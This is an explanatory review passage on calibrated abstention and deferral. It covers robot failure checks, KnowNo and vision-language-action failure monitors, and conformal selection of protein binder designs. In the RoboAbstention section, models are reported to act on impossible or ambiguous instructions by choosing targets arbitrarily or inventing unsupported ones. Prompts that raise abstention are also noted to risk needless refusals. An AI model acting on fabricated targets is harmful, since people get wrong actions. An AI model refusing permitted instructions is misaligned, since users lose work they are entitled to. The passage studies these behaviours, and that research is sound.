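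In 4.8% of attempts, the mechanism did not pull the elastic bands fully clear. The robot carried on when it detected this, because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and an insertion takes only 1 to 4 seconds once the item is at the bin. But the bands can fling an item back out, and they caused 19% of the drops. For every 100,000 attempts overall, these attempts account for about 2,900 successes and 700 drops, or about four successes per drop. If we ignore other defects, stopping all of them would be worthwhile when clearing up a drop costs more than the robot time for four stows, which is about a minute. Sending a person to the robot could easily cost more than that. Hudson and colleagues say the robot's behaviour here has to change, and they are developing a model to decide which attempts to abort.

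The force checks also miss some failures. A soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downward and slid to the floor. The checks missed this because soft items do not transmit force reliably. Very thin items cause a similar problem, since the gripper flexes by about as much as their thickness. Hudson and colleagues suggest also watching the item with cameras during insertion.

These checks have not made the robots much slower than people. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people working on the same floor averaged 243.

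### An earlier robot that ranked its options

An earlier Amazon robot, Robin, lifted packages from piles with suction cups, using predictions of which picks would succeed. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained Robin's predictor on about 395,000 past picks. Useful clues included the package's height, the number of suction cups touching it and how flat its surface was. The predictor ranked the possible picks, and the robot made the highest-ranked one that its arm could reach without a collision.

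The same team's *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023) compares this ranking with hand-written rules, using about 1.16 million picks for each method. The ranking raised the success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%, with 19% fewer failures. Robin handles up to 6 million packages a day, so the improvement could prevent as many as 87,000 failed picks daily.

Robin does not need a threshold to choose a pick. It tries the best one available even if the chance of success is low, and gives up on a pile only when it finds no feasible pick. Adding a threshold would require first checking the predicted chances of success against actual results. Li and colleagues deliberately included extra failures in the training data, where about 15% of picks had failed, roughly twice the normal share. Training on such a sample can make the predicted chances too low without changing how the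 picks rank.

### Robots that ask

A stowing robot can test a doubtful fit by pushing, but no amount of pushing will reveal which of two bowls a person meant. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo for such cases. One of their examples is the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

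1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, which gives each one a probability.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled examples, keeps the options whose probabilities are high enough.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses.

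The letters make the probabilities easier to compare, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. A long description of the right step could score below a short description of the wrong one.

One wrong step can ruin a longer task, so KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences. It scores each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the model gave the correct steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.6. With a threshold based on these scores, the guarantee covers the complete plan.

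In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences. The target was a correct plan in 75% of trials. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level:

| | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
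| Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate, but a person had to help in 92% of trials. The robot completed 36 more tasks per 100 trials, so each extra success took about 2.6 trials with human help. Many of the robot's questions were unavoidable because the test was deliberately ambiguous, with some of the person's preferences missing from the model's instructions. A robot with clearer instructions should need to ask less often.

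KnowNo is also designed to keep the average number of options small, which is different from asking fewer questions. Choosing between two options interrupts a person about as much as choosing among four. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising the number of interruptions as future work.

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not how well the robot carries it out, so a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo produced an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the language model receives an accurate description of the objects in the scene.

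It also assumes that the person answers correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of the kitchen trials. If the person answered wrongly in a tenth of those trials, the share of correct plans could fall by about 7 percentage points, to 80%. The studies of deferred photographs and medical cases described earlier suggest that wrong answers are a real risk, although someone who gave the original instruction should at least know which bowl they meant.

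Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 in KnowNo, without running the physical robot. The model tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. With this poor model, the system still met its target for correct plans, but only because it asked a person for help more often, in 86% of cases.

### Predicting failure during a movement

KnowNo depends on a written list of plans. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no list to choose from. A robot using one of these models needs some other sign that an attempt is likely to fail.

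Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate the chance that the current attempt will succeed, and update it as the robot works. Their method measures how closely the model's internal state resembles states from successful demonstrations. It gives every moment in those demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the list from the internal state. When *n* moments look the same to the network, its best prediction is the average of their lists. Random signs tend to cancel out, so the average squared value is

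1 ÷ *n*

A state that matches 4 demonstration moments scores about 0.25, while one that matches 100 scores about 0.01, so a high score means the state is unfamiliar. The network also accounts for time, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem afterwards. A final formula converts the scores into a probability, using two adjustable numbers fitted to past successes and failures.

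On a standard set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, VLAConf ranked failed attempts as riskier than successful ones with an AUROC of 0.876. A simple linear model using the same kind of internal data reached 0.731. Predicting the average success rate for every attempt gave a lower calibration error than VLAConf, 0.017 against 0.062, but an AUROC of only 0.5, because a constant score, like 0.33 for every machine in the repair shop, can't separate likely failures from likely successes.

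Huang and colleagues then used the scores to decide when a stronger control system should briefly take over. In 300 simulated attempts, handing over in 10% of them raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, so 30 handovers produced 18 more successes. Handing over in a random 9% of attempts raised the rate only to 89.7%. However, VLAConf's success rate was only 92.0% with handovers in 30% of attempts. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the method selected attempts using complete recordings, which a working robot would not have.

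VLAConf also gave useful probabilities in simulations with different objects, layouts, camera angles and lighting. But Huang and colleagues refitted the final formula for each set of changes, using labelled attempts under the new conditions. A robot that meets an unexpected change would not have those labels. Even after refitting, VLAConf appears to have made a few very confident errors under some changes in lighting and wording.

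The evidence from a physical robot is weaker. Over 151 attempts, Huang and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Always stating the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
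| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

We calculated the last column from the success counts, which gives it an advantage because nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand. Still, VLAConf did no better than a constant prediction on any of the three tasks, so these results give little reason to rely on its probabilities outside simulation.

### Training the model's own confidence

Some vision-language-action models already assign probabilities to their movements. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, found that the probabilities from one such model, OpenVLA, were no use for predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. He then trained the model on pairs of moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task until its confidence was at least 0.2 higher in the successful one. This raised the AUROC, calculated the same way, to 0.73.

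The training changed the network that controls the arm, and the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. Three training runs succeeded on 58, 54 and 53 of 100 test cases, so the drop could be chance. Godwin also trained a simple linear model to predict failure from the unchanged network's internal data. Its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for CalVLA's best result, but this difference could also be chance. A builder therefore has good reason to try a separate predictor first, since it cannot make the robot's movements worse. Zhang and colleagues' results for language models support the same conclusion.

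Godwin ran all the tests in simulation. He did not test CalVLA under distribution shift, choose a threshold for an alarm or measure whether stopping the robot would help.

### Failure alarms when conditions change

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) deals with distribution shift more directly. It builds on SAFE, a method that uses a small network to estimate the risk of failure from the model's internal state. SAFE raises an alarm when the estimated risk passes a threshold that varies during the attempt. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past successful attempts, so the threshold can be wrong when conditions change.

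SAFECAST adds attempts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. Rajaprakash and colleagues then tested it on larger changes, including new tasks and different lighting. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that set off an alarm. The models π₀, π₀-FAST and OpenVLA controlled the robots.

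| | π₀, physical robot | π₀-FAST, physical robot | π₀, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but for π₀ on the physical robot, raising an alarm on every attempt gave an F1 score of 0.73, higher than either method. SAFECAST averaged 0.54 there over nine thresholds and reached 0.67 at its best one. Constant alarms score well partly because F1 doesn't count good attempts that are allowed to continue. The score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the attempts failed, so constant alarms would catch every failure but also stop the 42% that succeeded. To choose between the methods, a user would need to know how many good attempts each one stopped and how much those stops wasted.

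Training in simulation and calibrating on the physical robot gave an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for doing both with the smaller set of physical attempts. Developers can therefore collect fewer failures on real robots. But adding more kinds of change to the training data, such as different lighting and table textures, did not generally help. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that SAFECAST may do worse on changes outside its training data and that it does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

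*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) tested a monitor that pauses a robot arm when the model's internal state is too far from those in normal operation. Without the monitor, the robot's built-in protective stop halted the arm in all 20 trials that led it toward the edge of its reach. With the monitor, the protective stop halted the arm in four trials, and the monitor paused it earlier in the other 16. The robot finished none of these tasks either way, so the benefit was an earlier stop.

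The monitor's accuracy varied widely between types of task. On simulated tasks absent from its training data, its AUROC was 0.97 for one group and 0.58 for another. A confidence score can also help a robot find a better movement before it has to stop. Lyu and colleagues used a separate score to choose among several movements proposed by the model, which raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 56% to 73%.

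### Instructions a robot should not carry out

Some instructions should make a robot hold back before it moves. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 6,069 such instructions based on 1,250 images from robotics datasets. Some refer to an object that isn't there or could mean any of several objects. Others are impossible, contradict themselves or depend on a sense the robot lacks, such as smell. A model passes if it points out the problem or asks a question instead of planning the action.

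Of the six models in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B came last with 9.2%. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did about as well as smaller ones, and more reasoning made them abstain less. The study dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

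The models handled missing objects much better than ambiguous ones. On average they abstained on 41.3% of instructions that named an object absent from the scene, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was choosing arbitrarily among possible targets. In another 430 cases, the model invented a target that the image did not support.

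The benchmark counts all these failures equally, although some would waste far more than others. Moving the wrong wooden block wastes a few seconds, and someone can move it back. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for an object it could not see and then continue with the task. The benchmark also counts this as a failure, but searching is a sensible fallback if the robot stops when it finds nothing.

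Changing the prompt made a large difference. Yeke and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of the tasks:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules that allow abstaining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples of abstaining | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Many of the failures under the default prompt came from the models treating every instruction as one to carry out, so the low scores don't mean that they could not recognise the problems. GPT-5.4 Mini judged all the answers, including its own, though its judgments matched human labels 97.5% of the time in an earlier check.

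RoboAbstention contains no instructions that a robot should obey, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgment or only made them refuse more often. If 50 of every 1,000 instructions in ordinary use should not be carried out, raising the abstention rate on those from 18.2% to 90.8% would prevent about 36 wrong actions. But if the same prompt made the robot refuse 4% of the other 950 instructions, it would cause 38 needless refusals. The change might still be worthwhile, because a needless question usually wastes less than a wrong action. Researchers would need paired tasks like those in *AGENTABSTAIN* to find out whether it is.

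## Choosing which laboratory experiments to run

A laboratory may wait weeks for a result, whereas a stowing robot that gives up on an attempt can start another within half a minute. A model can also propose candidates far faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a search for small proteins that attach to scorpion toxins. The model generated 318,484 designs, according to Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026), and two laboratories tested 211 of them, or about one in 1,500.

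Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, guesses that laboratory tests for an earlier Anthropic campaign cost more than $100,000, or very roughly $100 per design. At that price, testing all 318,484 designs would cost about $32 million.

A fixed budget pays for a fixed number of tests, so the number of successes depends on precision. A laboratory that can afford 200 tests gets 20 successes at 10% precision and 60 at 30%. Coverage matters less than it did in the repair shop, where every machine set aside stayed broken. A laboratory that needs only a few good compounds can ignore most of the pool, including many compounds that would have worked.

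### Conformal selection

Laboratories usually order tests in batches. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, picks a batch while limiting its false discovery rate, the expected share of failures among the candidates selected. It needs a model that scores candidates and a set of calibration cases, which are past candidates with known results that played no part in training the model. It works as follows:

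1. For each new candidate, count the calibration cases that scored at least as high and still failed.
2. Add one, then divide by the number of calibration cases plus one. The result is the candidate's p-value, and a low one means that few failures have scored so well.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest. With *m* candidates and a target of *q*, the candidate in position *k* gets a cut-off of *q* × *k* ÷ *m*.
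4. Find the last candidate whose p-value is no higher than its cut-off. Select that candidate and all those before it, or nothing if no candidate qualifies.

The last two steps are the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which statisticians have used since 1995. Suppose a laboratory has 99 calibration cases, five new compounds and a target of 20%:

| Compound | Failures that scored at least as high | p-value | Cut-off |
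|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C | 12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| D | 14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| E | 40 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

D is the last compound within its cut-off, so the laboratory tests A, B, C and D, even though C misses its own cut-off. The procedure picks the longest list whose estimated failure rate is within the target. Multiplying a compound's p-value by the number of candidates gives a cautious estimate of how many failures would score at least as well as that compound. For the list ending at D, this is 5 × 0.15, or 0.75 failures in four tests, or 19%. For the list ending at C, it is 0.65 failures in three tests, or 22%.

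The guarantee holds for any model, provided the calibration cases and new candidates are exchangeable (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *ACS*). A poor model tends to produce short lists instead of bad ones. The guarantee applies to the average over many batches, so a single list of four could still contain two failures.

The target failure rate should depend on costs, and the usual levels of 10% or 20% can be much too strict. If a test costs $100 and a success is worth $1,000, any compound with more than a 10% chance of success is worth testing, even if most of the batch fails. A strict target makes more sense when every selected compound goes straight into an expensive next stage.

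### When successes become rarer

Records of past experiments can contain a larger share of successes than a new pool of candidates. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how much this can raise the false discovery rate. If 20% of the calibration cases failed but 80% of the new candidates would fail, the rate can approach 40% when the target is 10%.

The problem comes from step 2, which divides by all the calibration cases. Only a fifth of those are failures, so even a failure with a very low score gets a p-value of about 0.20. A failure is therefore five times as likely to fall below a given cut-off as it would be if p-values ran all the way up to 1. When only a fifth of the new candidates are failures, the two effects cancel. When four fifths are, four times as many failures get through. If the target is no higher than the share of failures in the calibration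 data, the worst case for a large sample is

false discovery rate = target × share of failures in the new pool ÷ share of failures in the calibration data

One remedy is to divide by the number of known failures plus one. The success rates then no longer matter, as long as old and new failures have similar scores. But the method then requires many known failures. With 99, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. If there are 1,000 candidates and the target is 10%, the cut-off doesn't reach 0.01 until position 100, so the method must select at least 100 candidates or none. If the pool contains only 30 successes, any non-empty list would be at least 70% failures. To meet its target on average, the method would have to return an empty list at least six times in seven.

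Choi's other remedy is to test a random sample of the new pool first. In one example, 199 of 999 calibration cases failed, so dividing by all the cases has the same effect as dividing by the failures alone and raising the target from 10% to 50%. If the laboratory tests 100 of the new candidates at random and 80 fail, using that failure rate lowers the adjusted target to about 12.5%. Adding the old failures to the new ones gives finer p-values, but this is safe only if both kinds have similar scores.

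### Choosing the target after seeing the list

With a target of 10%, the laboratory in the example would test only compound A. A manager with room for four tests might see this and switch to 20%. The guarantee for 20% doesn't cover that decision, because it assumes the laboratory would have used 20% regardless of the scores.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, offer a method for laboratories that want to choose later. It produces a series of lists, each with an estimated share of failures, and the laboratory can look at them all before choosing one. This flexibility comes with a different guarantee:

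average of (actual share of failures ÷ estimated share) ≤ 1

This guarantee limits the average ratio of actual to estimated failure rates, so the average failure rate can still exceed the average estimate. Suppose half of a laboratory's lists have an estimate of 10% and contain 5% failures, while the other half have an estimate of 50% and contain 75%. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, so their average is 1 and the guarantee holds. But the lists contain 40% failures on average, while the estimates average 30%. For this reason, Zhu and Simeone describe the average estimate as only an approximate upper limit on the false discovery rate. A laboratory that knows how many tests it can run may still prefer this method, since fixing a target error rate can produce a list of any length.

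### How well scores pick out protein binders

Protein binders are small proteins designed to attach to a target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target. Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* recalls that scientists once had to screen billions of candidates to find a useful antibody. With current design tools, tens of attempts are often enough.

Much of the selection now happens on a computer. A structure-prediction model predicts how a design and its target would fit together and gives the result a confidence score. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Bennett and colleagues found that filtering designs this way raised success rates nearly tenfold.

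Overath and colleagues (2025) later compared such scores on a collection of 3,766 tested designs. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, rescored 3,532 of these with newer models. Of the rescored designs, 391 (11%) had bound. He measured ranking quality by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each binder's position in the ranked list. AlphaFold3, the best model in the earlier comparison, scored 0.55. The best of the newer models scored 0.62, and an ensemble of three scored 0.66. The ensemble's advantage suggests that the models make partly different mistakes, so one model may reject a design that another would accept.

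Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then used this ensemble in a new campaign. Two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, followed a 16,000-word protocol. For each of 16 targets, they chose where a binder should attach, ran open-source design tools and produced ranked lists of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested the designs without knowing their ranks. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one binder.

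Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical success rate at 10–15%. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, suggests several reasons for the improvement, including newer tools and the use of targets that earlier competitions had already explored. Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders, so the total depends little on how Shanehsazzadeh reconciled the two laboratories' results.

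The confidence scores had an average precision of 0.52 on these designs, compared with 0.31 for a random order. They did better than chance on 12 of the 13 targets with enough results to judge. These results probably understate the scores' value, because the designs had already passed a filter based on the same three models. The Claude models' own rankings were also based on other criteria, such as diversity and risk, but did no better than the scores.

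### What testing only the top designs would save

The laboratories tested whole lists, so the results show what a smaller order would have found. This table covers the 41 lists from the three main campaigns:

| Designs tested per list | Total tests | Success rate | Binders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 41 | 49% | 20 |
| Top 5 | 205 | 44% | about 90 |
| Top 10 | 410 | 39% | about 160 |
| All 30 | 1,230 | 28% | 350 |

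Testing only the top five on each list would have avoided 83% of the tests and found about a quarter of the binders. It would have found at least one binder for 13 of the 14 targets that had any. The exception was BBF-14, an artificial barrel-shaped protein whose three binders ranked 20th, 21st and 27th on their lists. But most targets had three lists and therefore three chances. Of the 36 lists that contained a binder, 9 had none in the top five.

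Designs ranked 11th to 30th still bound about 23% of the time, above the rate Anthropic calls typical. A laboratory that could use every binder should have tested these designs too if one more binder was worth more than about 4.3 tests.

A laboratory that wanted only one binder from each list could have tested the top five designs on all 41 lists, then the remaining 25 designs on the 14 lists that had not yet yielded a binder. This would have taken 555 tests instead of 1,230 and still found a binder on all 36 lists that had one. The laboratory would have had to wait for results twice, but Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* gives a time of under 21 days for 1,260 designs, so for many projects the delay would be worth it.

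The scores were much less useful for deciding which targets to skip. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, and only 3 of 90 bound to BBF-14. Yet the median confidence for these targets was about 0.7, just below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. A threshold strict enough to exclude the MBP designs would also have excluded many of the designs that bound to VEGF-A.

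A single threshold for all targets would also have made the system abstain too often. The prediction models mostly failed to reproduce the structure of SpCas9, a gene-editing enzyme, so designs for it scored close to zero when Shanehsazzadeh rescored them after the campaign. One of those designs bound tightly, although it had ranked 29th out of 30. Scores were also a poor guide to how tightly a binder would attach. The tightest of the 12 binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, had ranked 15th.

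Calibrating on one target and selecting designs for another would be risky because failure rates differ between targets. On TREM2, 20% of the designs failed, compared with 89% on EGFR. By Choi's formula, a laboratory that calibrated conformal selection on TREM2 for a 10% false discovery rate could see a rate of up to 44% on EGFR.

### Later results

In the scorpion project, 17 of the 211 designs tested (8%) met the criteria. This success rate is lower than 27%, but the two can't be compared fairly because the scorpion project's criteria were stricter. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı*, a design had to give similar results in both laboratories, bind strongly enough and not bind to an unrelated human protein.

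Eleven of the 60 designs for a single toxin passed, or 18%. The other 151 designs were meant to bind several toxins, but only 6 passed and none bound more than one toxin. At the single-toxin rate, the same 151 tests would have produced about 28 binders. Trying for several toxins may still have been reasonable, because a protein that neutralised many venoms would be worth far more than one that worked on a single toxin, and the cost rule allows a lower chance of success when *V* is higher.

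These success rates also depend on what the laboratory measures. Anthropic has not tested whether any of the 17 proteins neutralises venom. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, an antibody researcher quoted by Infobae, says that finding a compound that binds to a toxin is relatively easy but turning it into a medicine is hard. A score that predicts binding well could therefore be poor at predicting which designs are useful.

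A very small number of successful designs can be enough if one of them is good. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that the company Divergence Labs used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for a possible food-allergy treatment. Early experiments found 3 that bound the immune molecule IgE and 20 that could detach it from immune cells. Three of those 20 appeared to do this better than the standard drug.

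### Testing in order to learn

A laboratory that tests only high-scoring candidates gets no results for the others, just as the repair shop learned nothing about the machines it set aside. If Anthropic had ordered only the top five designs from each list, all 15 tests on BBF-14 would have failed. The laboratory might reasonably have concluded that these methods did not work on that target, and it would not have learned that designs further down the lists bound 23% of the time.

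Even the design in 30th place had passed a filter, so the campaign provides little evidence about the designs that the models discarded. Some limited evidence comes from a campaign against TNFα, after which Shanehsazzadeh ordered 30 more designs from those left over, using a fixed rule based on their confidence scores. Two of them bound, the same number as among the 30 that the model had chosen. These numbers are too small to show that the two groups were equally good, but the model had clearly left out some binders.

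A laboratory can test a wide range of designs without learning why some of them work. The seven main design tools in the August campaign had success rates between 22% and 43%, but the Claude models chose which tools to use for each target. Most Genie 3 designs came from the campaign and targets with the lowest success rates, so the tool's results may reflect hard targets rather than a poor tool. Wilke criticises the campaign for not finding out which design methods work best. Assigning tools to targets at random would have allowed a fair comparison with the same number of tests.

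The campaign shows roughly how many binders a laboratory loses by exploring. Most designed binders consist only of coils called helices, but the protocol included some that did not. Of the 125 tested designs of this kind, 16 (13%) bound, compared with 28% of the others. At the higher rate, about 20 more would have bound. The laboratory would recover that loss in its next campaign of 1,320 designs if what it learned raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. A laboratory on its last round of tests can't recover the loss, so it should test only its best candidates.

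Adaptyv calls the August campaign an "open-loop" experiment because the models never received the results. The company expects future systems to learn from each batch before choosing the next. Faster and cheaper tests make this more practical. BigHat Biosciences, another company in TechRadar's report, used Claude and automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 versions of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. For one fragment, the best version bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original.

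Learning during selection creates a statistical problem, because ordinary conformal selection requires the laboratory to fix its model before it looks at the calibration results. Gui and colleagues' method relaxes this requirement:

1. Rank the calibration cases and new candidates together by score.
2. Set aside the least promising one for good. If its result is known, reveal it.
3. Use what has been revealed to retrain the model and reorder the rest, if that seems useful.
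4. Stop when the estimated share of failures among the remaining candidates falls to the target, and select those candidates.

The guarantee holds because the laboratory can't use the hidden results of the remaining cases to reorder them. It can also use the results of any set-aside candidates it tests. In simulations, retraining on the revealed results helped the method find more of the good candidates. Gui and colleagues also applied the method to drug-discovery data, where a chemist might reorder the candidates to favour compounds unlike those already tested.

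A laboratory that plans several rounds can therefore reserve some of each round's tests for a random sample of the candidates it would normally reject, as the repair shop did in its experiment on its hardest machines. If the laboratory's best candidates succeed 40% of the time and the rejected ones 5%, using 20 tests on rejected candidates yields about seven fewer successes than using them on the best ones. The sample should be random because a chemist's favourites among the rejected candidates could succeed more often than the rest.
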